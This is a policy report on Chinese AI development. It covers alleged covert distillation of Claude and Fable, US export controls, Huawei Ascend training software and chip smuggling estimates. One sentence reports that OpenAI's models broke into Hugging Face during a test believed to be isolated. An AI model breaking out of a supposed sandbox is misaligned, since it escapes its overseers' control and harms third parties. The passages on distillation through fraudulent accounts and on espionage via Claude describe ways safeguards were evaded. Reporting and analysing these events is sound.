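All of these products started from a model pretrained at great expense. The companies releasing them have also kept making their models larger, and K3 has almost three times as many parameters as K2. K3's developer was so short of chips that it had to turn customers away, and it would have had little reason to train a larger model if pretraining no longer mattered. Grogan is right that a company can skip a new pretraining run for a generation or more, especially when it is catching up. The evidence does not show that a developer can stay at the frontier that way, and large-scale post-training also requires a cluster.

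### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

In its original form, distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token:

Loss = −Σ teacher's probability × log(student's probability)

If the teacher model gives one word a 60% chance and another 30%, the student model learns both numbers, while ordinary text would show it only the word the writer chose. Training on these probabilities requires the teacher's weights or a service that reveals the probabilities. Customers of a closed model usually see only finished text, but they can still collect many answers and train a student on them, or ask the teacher to grade the student's work.

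Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they dispute whether competitors may secretly do the same. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to get around its restrictions and collect its models' answers for training. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

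| Company | Exchanges | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Coding, computer use and working with tools |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding and working with tools |

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests across thousands of accounts. Anthropic traced some of the traffic to particular employees. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

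These exchanges were far too few to replace pretraining. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they totaled 6.8 billion tokens. Training a model with Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters on that much text takes about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.02% of the compute estimated for Kimi K2.5. Even at Fable's later price of $50 per million tokens, the text would have cost $340,000. If the exchanges were ten times as long, the compute share would be 0.2% and the cost $3.4 million. For that money, a company could get examples of the skills it lacked without working out how to produce them.

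Anthropic argued that these companies' progress had misled people into thinking that export controls were failing. It didn't measure how much Claude's answers had improved any Chinese model, so nobody can tell how much of the progress came from Claude. It also argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. Training on collected answers needs very little compute by the calculation above, so the argument is more convincing for reinforcement learning, where the student model has to make many attempts of its own.

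The White House joined the dispute after K3 came out. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. He said Moonshot had built an internal system that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He cited information held by the government, but researchers interviewed by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of public evidence.

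Users had noticed that K3 sometimes called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of answers. That suggests K3's training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show that Moonshot collected the text secretly, because many of Claude's answers are on the web. The Decoder suggests distillation may also explain K3's poor results at writing attacks. The public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, so a model trained on their output would see few examples. It's also possible that Moonshot put little effort into that skill.

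DeepSeek had answered an earlier suspicion in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It wrote that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that web pages in its pretraining data contained some. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded to the accusations about K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), calling them baseless and mentioning how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. The short interval makes it unlikely that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out distillation late in training, which can take much less time.

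The ministry also said that many American companies distil Chinese models. This is true of at least one, Thinking Machines, which used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic's terms forbid what it accused the Chinese companies of doing. According to @IT, American companies complain of broken terms of service rather than copyright infringement because the law on copyright in models is unsettled.

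Kratsios also tried to separate legitimate distillation from covert distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him as calling the legitimate kind vital to open innovation, while the administration condemned the covert kind.

### Two US attempts to control models

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the first US export control on model weights, as part of a larger rule about chips. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most countries. The rule exempted published weights, just as export controls mostly exempt published encryption code. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something better. Customers abroad could keep using a hosted model, because the weights stayed on the company's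 servers.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. The threshold would have tracked the capability of later models poorly. By Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, Grok 4 would have needed a licence, but GPT-5, a more capable model, would not. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's capability with about a seventeenth of the threshold compute.

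The second attempt was to control access to a service. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreign citizens living in the United States. Anthropic had reported that a preview of Mythos could find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that this ability reportedly prompted the directive. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The department then authorised release to certain trusted partners, and within weeks Anthropic had restored part of the service.

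The directive worked within days because Anthropic held the only usable copies. It could also be reversed, unlike a public release. But although it was aimed at foreigners, it also cut off American customers. A narrower order would have depended on verifying each user's identity, and the 24,000 fraudulent accounts show how hard that is when a well-funded company wants access.

A hosted service has another advantage for a government, because the company can see what its customers do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no AI company could have noticed or closed its accounts.

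That control can also obstruct defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a test that OpenAI had wrongly believed was isolated. Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It instead used a GLM model, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies as GLM-5.2.

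After Moonshot published K3, the US government could no longer stop its use by giving an order to one company. It could still punish Moonshot or forbid American companies to use the model, and officials suggested both in July. Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed a letter against restrictions on open models, which had 235 signatories within the week. A ban on use would mainly have hurt American companies, since the Chinese army and other users abroad would have kept their copies.

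The lag between closed and open models limits how long an order like the June directive can keep a new capability from spreading. Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, so a rival would wait about that long for a comparable open model, or less if distillation helped. UK AISI treats this interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses, but the June directive briefly took those models away from defenders too.

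## Chinese chips and the software needed to train on them

Chinese companies have growing reasons to build their training clusters from Chinese chips, and Huawei's Ascend is the leading option. PyTorch is free, but models train quickly and reliably with it only on chips that have good kernels, compilers and communication software, and engineers have done most of that work for Nvidia's chips. A developer that switches to Ascend has to use less mature software, and Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly gave up training a model on Ascend because of persistent technical problems. By late 2026 the chip shortage was a larger obstacle than the software.

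### One matrix multiplication on two kinds of chip

Most of the arithmetic in a training run is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In PyTorch this takes one line, `C = A @ B`, whatever the chip. PyTorch checks which device holds the matrices and passes the job to software for that device.

| Step | Nvidia | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Connect PyTorch to the chip | Code built into PyTorch | torch_npu, a plug-in from Huawei |
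| Choose a kernel | cuBLAS, a CUDA library | CANN's own library |
| Multiply the numbers | Tensor cores | Cube units |
| Exchange results with other chips | NCCL | HCCL |

On an Nvidia chip, cuBLAS chooses one of many kernels that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for different table sizes and number formats, and CUDA starts it. The kernel divides C into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one of the chip's processing units. That unit repeatedly fetches a strip of A and a strip of B from HBM, multiplies them in small blocks on circuits called tensor cores, and adds up the results.

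An Ascend chip does much the same with different parts. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's Pangu Team, explains that the chip's Cube units multiply two 16-by-16 blocks at a time. Separate Vector units handle most other operations, such as rescaling numbers between layers.

The chip can lose speed at each step. For example, the software has to pad a table 100 numbers wide to 112, the next multiple of 16, which makes 11% of the multiplications useless. Huawei's engineers made the sides of their model's tables multiples of 256, so that the pieces still fit the blocks of 16 after the software divides a table among several chips.

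Fetching numbers from memory can also take longer than multiplying them. One table of weights in a Pangu Ultra MoE expert has 7,680 rows and 2,048 columns. The times below are for a chip roughly like Huawei's Ascend 910B, which does 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second and reads 1.6 terabytes a second from memory.

| Tokens the expert receives | Time to multiply | Time to move the data |
|---|---|---|
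| 8,192 | 0.81 milliseconds | 0.12 milliseconds |
| 128 | 0.013 milliseconds | 0.021 milliseconds |

When a matrix multiplication covers only 128 tokens, the Cube units are idle at least 40% of the time. Mixture-of-experts models often produce multiplications this small because each expert processes only some of the tokens.

Nvidia's chips have the same problems, but programmers have spent many more years reducing them. A missing kernel is a bigger problem. Researchers often write their own CUDA kernels for new methods, and these don't run on Ascend until someone rewrites them for CANN. In the meantime, developers have to use slower substitutes or run the work on the server's CPU.

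### Huawei's training runs

Huawei trained a large model on its own chips by spring 2025. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a 135-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. The Pangu Team trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The training took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula, three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.

Much of the work went into keeping the chips busy. The software divided the model's layers among eight groups of chips, which passed results along like stations on an assembly line. The last groups have nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first groups finish early. With p groups and n batches of text, the idle share is:

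Idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

With eight groups and 16 batches, the idle share is 7 ÷ (7 + 16), or 30%. The engineers then gave each group six short stretches of the model instead of one long one, so each batch passes through the groups six times in smaller steps. This cuts the idle share to 7 ÷ (7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%.

This and other adjustments brought utilisation to 43%. New kernels raised it to 52%, so the same hardware did about 21% more useful work. One kernel sends finished parts of a multiplication to other chips while it calculates the rest. Another calculates attention with fewer memory reads and writes, as FlashAttention does on Nvidia chips.

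Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, was harder to train efficiently because tokens have to travel to experts on other chips. Utilisation started at 18.9% on about 4,000 chips and reached 30% on about 6,000. The engineers reduced traffic between servers and ran the remaining communication at the same time as calculation. They also moved experts from busy chips to idle ones during training.

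They also adapted the model to the chips. They simulated the speed of about 10,000 designs instead of training many candidates. The design they chose had 61 layers and ran nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. One advantage was that its layers, together with the extra work at the end of the model, divided evenly among the groups of chips.

These figures come from a company that wants to sell Ascend chips, and its engineers could get help from the people who designed the hardware and wrote CANN. The figures show what experts can achieve with Ascend, but an ordinary customer couldn't expect the same result on a first attempt.

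### A food-delivery company trains on 50,000 Chinese chips

Better evidence came in June 2026 from Meituan, a food-delivery company whose AI team started in 2023. Its LongCat-2.0 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that Meituan used 50,000 Chinese chips and didn't name their maker. Meituan's account of the run mentions HCCL, Huawei's communication software, so Huawei is the likely supplier.

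Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists more than 35 trillion training tokens, which implies about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, about the same as DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) describes LongCat-2.0 as the largest of its kind.

Keeping so many chips running together is difficult with any supplier. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour. After each stop, the software has to work around the faulty machine and restart from the last saved copy of the model. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Meituan cut its average daily failure rate by more than 70%. It did this by handling HCCL errors better, recovering from faults automatically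 and letting the run continue with more or fewer chips.

A chip can also return a wrong number without crashing, which may spoil the model before anyone notices. Meituan wrote kernels that always give identical results for the same calculation, so that its software could compare them bit by bit. The company reports that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model.

According to xyzlabs in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, Meituan raised utilisation 1.5-fold, to over 30%. The three mixture-of-experts runs can be compared by how much text each chip processed.

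| Model | Chips | Utilisation | Tokens a day | Tokens per chip a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 39% | 273 billion | 133 million |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascends | 30% | 126 billion | 21 million |
| LongCat-2.0 | 50,000 Chinese chips | over 30% | over 1 trillion | over 20 million |

Meituan needed about five Chinese chips to do the work of one H800, after adjusting for the larger number of active parameters in LongCat-2.0. The difference in utilisation explains at most a factor of 1.3 and slower chips explain nearly all the rest, so better software could close only a small part of the gap. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

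The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that LongCat-2.0 beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two tests of fixing real software, but fell behind them on mathematics and science. Outsiders can't confirm from the published weights which chips Meituan used to train the model.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt and its plans for V5

DeepSeek had more trouble than Meituan. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that Chinese officials encouraged the company to use Ascend chips after it released R1. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on them but ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team never completed a successful run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went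 back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for running the model.

According to outside experts cited by SiliconANGLE (2025), Ascend systems had unstable chips, slow links between them and inferior software. Any of these could ruin a long training run, and the reports don't establish which one did. A Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, probably describes the same episode. It adds that DeepSeek had tried other Chinese chips, and that some of the Nvidia chips it turned to were allegedly smuggled.

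Accounts differ on which chips were used to train DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026. Huawei said its chips did some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* cites two people in the chip industry who said DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia chips for training. Both accounts can be true if Huawei's Ascend chips did a small part of the work.

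In June a team that included Huawei post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that the team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. This demands more memory and communication between chips than running the model, but pretraining requires many more chips to work for much longer.

V5 would be that test. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Later reports disagree about how far the work has got:

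- TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), citing a Chinese newspaper's report of 3 November, describes the training as a plan.
- Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects full training on the Ascend 950 to come in 2027.
- A Wall Street Journal article from later in November, carried by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek has already been training V5 on Ascend chips.

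DeepSeek may have begun with trials and scheduled the main run for 2027. Judging by the plan, the company now thinks Ascend is worth the risk, a large change from 2025, but that judgment will remain unproven unless it finishes a model on the chips.

### How long it takes to leave CUDA

Most Chinese developers have built their training tools around CUDA, so changing chips also means changing those tools. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) compares this to rebuilding part of a factory. James Wang, who develops models at a research institute in Shanghai, estimated that moving to Huawei's Ascend chips would add at least 50% to his team's time and costs, according to VTC News' *Chip nội địa phát triển*, which draws on a South China Morning Post report.

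A Beijing engineer said the effort depends on the model. For a well-known open model such as DeepSeek's, two or three engineers might need an extra month, because others have already adapted much of the code. For a new design like Kimi K3, it could take about ten engineers more than six months.

Ten engineers for six months is five years of labour, a small expense for a company that can afford a frontier training run. The delay is a bigger problem, because open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months in early 2026, and another six months could more than double a company's lag. A developer that can still get Nvidia chips therefore has a good reason to put off switching to Chinese ones.

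DeepSeek and Huawei have tried to make it easier for others to write software for Huawei's Ascend chips. In September 2026 they released tools based on TileLang, a language in which a programmer describes how to divide a calculation into tiles. A compiler then produces code for a particular kind of chip. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that TileLang also supports chips from Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and that the companies tuned the Ascend version on a linked group of 128 Ascend 950s. A kernel written in TileLang still needs tuning for each chip, but the programmer doesn't have to rewrite it from scratch.

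Google's experience shows that a rich developer can do without CUDA. Google started designing its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 2013 and began using it in 2015, but only to run finished models. A version that could train them followed in 2017. Google also wrote its own compiler, XLA, which turns a whole calculation into instructions for the chip, so programmers write fewer kernels by hand. In 2022 Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, on 6,144 TPUs at 46% utilisation.

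That was nine years after the project began and five years after the first training chip. Google had an easier task than Huawei because it controlled the chip, the compiler, the framework and the models, and at first had to satisfy only its own researchers. Outside customers took longer to win. In late 2025 Google was still working with Meta to make PyTorch run better on TPUs, although Anthropic was already a major customer.

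Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019, so its progress with software is roughly in line with Google's. But Huawei is at a disadvantage in manufacturing, because US controls deny it access to TSMC, which makes Google's chips, and to the best HBM, which Google can buy.

### The speed and number of Huawei's chips

The Ascend 950 family went on sale in 2026. Its 950DT version is meant for training and for the stage of inference that generates the answer. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) lists it with 144 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100 has, and links more than twice as fast as the H100's. Its arithmetic is much slower than the H100's. The 950PR, a sister chip, does 1,784 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Halving that gives an 8-bit speed of about 0.45 H100s, and the 950DT's speed appears to be similar.

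The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that each new generation should roughly double computing power. If so, Huawei's chips will compare with the H100 as follows:

| Chip | Year | Approximate 8-bit speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2025 | 2.3 |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 0.45 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 0.9 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 1.8 |
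| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 3.6 |

On this schedule, Huawei nearly matches the H100 five years late and passes Google's 2025 chip in 2029. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on technology policy, calculated from roadmaps published by autumn 2025 that the chip Nvidia planned for the third quarter of 2027 would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's chip of that year. Nvidia's chip was to combine four large processors in one package, so the gap per processor is smaller. Huawei has since moved the 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, which narrows the gap for a few months but doesn't change the trend.

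Huawei plans to connect more chips, in clusters of up to 100,000, and The Straits Times describes the company's claim that fast networking can compensate for slower processors. McGuire largely accepts this claim. When he worked on the question in government, analysts assumed that China could connect any number of chips without losing speed. He thinks the limit is how many chips China can make.

SMIC, China's most advanced contract manufacturer, makes Huawei's processors. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts SMIC's process three to five years behind TSMC's. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines. Each pass takes time and can introduce defects, which lower the yield (the share of chips that work).

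The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield for Ascend processors, the share that work, was close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. A silicon wafer has room for roughly 80 processors the size of the 910B. At a 40% yield, about 32 of them work, enough to make 16 of the 910C, which contains two processors. At 20%, a wafer would be enough for only eight 910Cs. Better yields can raise output without new machines, so past growth in output is weak evidence of how many machines SMIC has.

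Past sales are also a poor guide to SMIC's capacity because TSMC made many of the processors in earlier Ascend chips. Huawei obtained those processors in violation of US controls. McGuire points out that outsiders don't know how many processors came from SMIC, so its real capacity could be lower than Huawei's sales suggested.

Memory may be even harder to supply. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is three to four years behind the world's best, according to CEIAS. US rules have also restricted China's imports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about two million HBM stacks in 2026. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips.

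Huawei plans to make more than that, around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Stockpiled memory and Huawei's own memory designs could each explain part of the difference, and the forecast for CXMT may also have been too low. For 2025, McGuire cites a US Commerce Department estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips, while others expected millions.

In comparable units, even the larger plans are modest:

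| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2025, US government estimate | 200,000 | under 200,000 |
| Huawei's planned output of its latest chip in 2026 | 750,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs planned for DeepSeek's new data centre | 160,000 | about 72,000 |
| Compute used by OpenAI at the end of 2025 | | 1.7 million |

A year of Huawei's planned chip production would supply about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI alone was using before that year began. Huawei has installed many of these chips in Horinger County in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centre sites. According to an Epoch AI analysis cited by Hindustan Times, the site has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

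The new chips could still make a large difference to DeepSeek. Its 72,000 H100-equivalents would be more than three times the 20,000 that Liang described to investors. If DeepSeek used all 160,000 chips for training at 30% of their 16-bit peak, they would supply about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is 17 times V4-Pro's pretraining compute but only a third of the estimate for Grok 4. The data centre is reportedly meant to run DeepSeek's models, so training would probably get only part of its capacity.

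### Whether software or manufacturing is the tighter limit

In 2025 DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend, and more of the same chips would hardly have helped. Software may have been only part of the problem, along with unstable chips and slow links between them. Meituan's run suggests that a team with enough time and skill can now overcome these problems. Software still makes Ascend slower and adds months to a new project, but developers can measure both effects and are reducing them.

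If better software raised utilisation on every Ascend 950 made in 2026 from 30% to 45%, an excellent result for a mixture-of-experts model, the chips would do 1.5 times as much work. That would be equivalent to raising production from 340,000 to 510,000 H100-equivalents, still less than a third of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. Closing the rest of the gap would take more and faster chips, and both depend on machines that SMIC and CXMT can't easily buy.

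Chinese developers' actions and statements suggest that they are short of compute. DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read in mid-November 2026 because it was moving chips to training, according to people cited by Hindustan Times. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that compute shortages had repeatedly slowed their research during the past year. Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team had earlier told a conference that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Leading researchers at the same conference said they needed better hardware.

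The two limits also make each other worse. Low utilisation wastes chips that are already scarce, and a company with few spare Ascends can do less testing of new kernels on a large cluster. A larger chip supply would therefore help the software improve too.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that export controls push Chinese companies to build a replacement for American technology. Before DeepSeek released V4, he said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if the company launched a model on Huawei's chips first. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told reporters that the controls were "forcing China to build an alternative stack". Nvidia would profit from selling more chips to China, but that doesn't determine whether Huang's argument is right.

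Every company that can't buy Nvidia chips is a possible buyer for Huawei, and large buyers help improve the product. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not American chipmakers, early access to V4. According to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek's V4 model will run on Huawei chips*, DeepSeek spent months rewriting parts of the model's code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer, Cambricon. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek is now also helping to shape Huawei's future chips. Huawei would have found it hard to get that kind of help from a company that had all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

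Supporters of the controls reply that China had already decided to replace American chips. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, says Chinese leaders believe they can't depend on technology from democratic countries. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. Officials also urged DeepSeek to train on Ascend chips even though its Nvidia chips worked better. The timing is not conclusive, though, because US restrictions on Huawei, which began in 2019, gave Beijing another reason to spend more.

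Beijing wanted self-sufficiency with or without export controls, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia when Ascend failed, and Moonshot reportedly trained K3 on Nvidia chips. Companies like these would probably have done much less to support Ascend if they could have bought Nvidia chips freely. Huang's argument is therefore strongest for software. Tools such as the Ascend version of TileLang will remain available to every Chinese developer even if the controls end.

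The argument is much weaker for manufacturing. More orders give SMIC and CXMT money and practice, but not the machines that the controls keep out of China. CEIAS reports that China has partly built prototypes of extreme ultraviolet machines, which are probably far from reliable. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China thinks tighter controls could speed up China's timeline, but adds that "it is going to take a while".

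Selling Nvidia chips freely would slow the growth of Ascend's software but immediately give Chinese developers more compute. Restricting sales does the reverse. The case for restriction is stronger for a government that cares most about the next two or three years, because Huawei can't replace the lost compute by then. Someone who expects the contest to last into the 2030s has more reason to worry that restriction will create a permanent competitor to CUDA.

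## Access to Nvidia chips from 2022 to the November 2026 rule

Restricting chip sales slows Chinese developers only if they can't get the chips another way. After the United States restricted sales in October 2022, they bought the versions that Nvidia designed to comply with each rule, paid smugglers for better ones and rented chips in data centres outside China. By the estimates below, these foreign chips made up more than 60% of China's compute in 2026. In November 2026 the United States restricted renting, the largest route its rules had left open.

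### Where China's compute comes from

The table gives estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, April 2026) groups chips by supply route. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates smuggling up to the end of 2025.

The last column gives central projections for the end of 2026 from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wanted tighter controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports IFP's total and its figure for renting. SANA's *الصين تلجأ إلى استئجار رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للالتفاف على القيود الأمريكية* reports IFP's figure for Chinese-made chips. According to Hindustan Times, IFP attributes about a fifth of the supply to smuggling. The figure for legal purchases is the total minus the other categories.

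| Route | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | IFP, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) | | about 1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | about 900,000 |
| Renting abroad | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | | about 1 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) | | 1.7 million |
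| Total | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | | 4.6 million |

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because the sellers publish accounts. A third of ChinaTalk's figure comes from the A800 and H800, which Nvidia could sell for only about a year. Nearly half comes from 1.5 million H20s, counted as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, which understates their usefulness for running models. The figure excludes gaming and workstation cards. Chinese companies bought more than a million of those from Nvidia in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

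Renting is much harder to count. ChinaTalk added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, allowed for undiscovered ones, and estimated that rented compute made up more than a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published on 24 November, uses a new model and puts the share at about a fifth. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research puts it at roughly 30% in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

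ChinaTalk also tried to check its total from the demand side. ChinaTalk's demand-side companion to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's AI work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are at work at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The close match with the supply-side total rules out very little, because any value from 10% to 30% is plausible according to the article. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

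The controls were leaky, but they still left China with only a modest share of the world's chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million is about an eighth of the global total and less than twice what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Smugglers divert chips from the legal supply chain and then sell them to buyers in China. Epoch AI estimated the size of this trade once from the diversions and once from the sales, since both should give about the same total.

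Indictments and news investigations described about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025. Two cases made up almost 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

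Some of these chips may never have reached China, which would make the total too high. Investigators also miss much of the trade, which makes it too low. In simplified form, the correction is:

Smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half the alleged compute reached China and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 564,000. It would be 1.4 million if they detected 10%, and 176,000 if they detected 80%. Nobody knows the true rate. Epoch AI used a central value of about 25%, partly because researchers have found similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. The median was 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

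The estimate from the buyers' end starts with the black market in China:

Chips smuggled in a year = vendors × chips sold by each ÷ share of the trade that goes through vendors

Journalists had found dozens of vendors, some selling a few chips at a time and others thousands. Multiplying 75 vendors by 2,000 chips each and dividing by a vendor share of 82% gives about 183,000 chips a year. Epoch AI again used ranges, including 38 to 150 vendors for 2024, and got a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

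The published estimate is a weighted average of the two simulations, with a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion cases because the indictments contain specific quantities. The range is narrower than that of either simulation, partly because a very high draw from one is rarely averaged with a very high draw from the other. It would have been wider if Epoch AI had assumed that errors in the two estimates are positively correlated.

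ChinaTalk's similar figure adds little confidence because ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by CNAS, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors from the same work. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Customs records offer more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole difference were AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

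Very small purchases are probably impossible to stop. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. That many chips is enough for the kind of military fine-tuning described earlier, but not for pretraining a large model.

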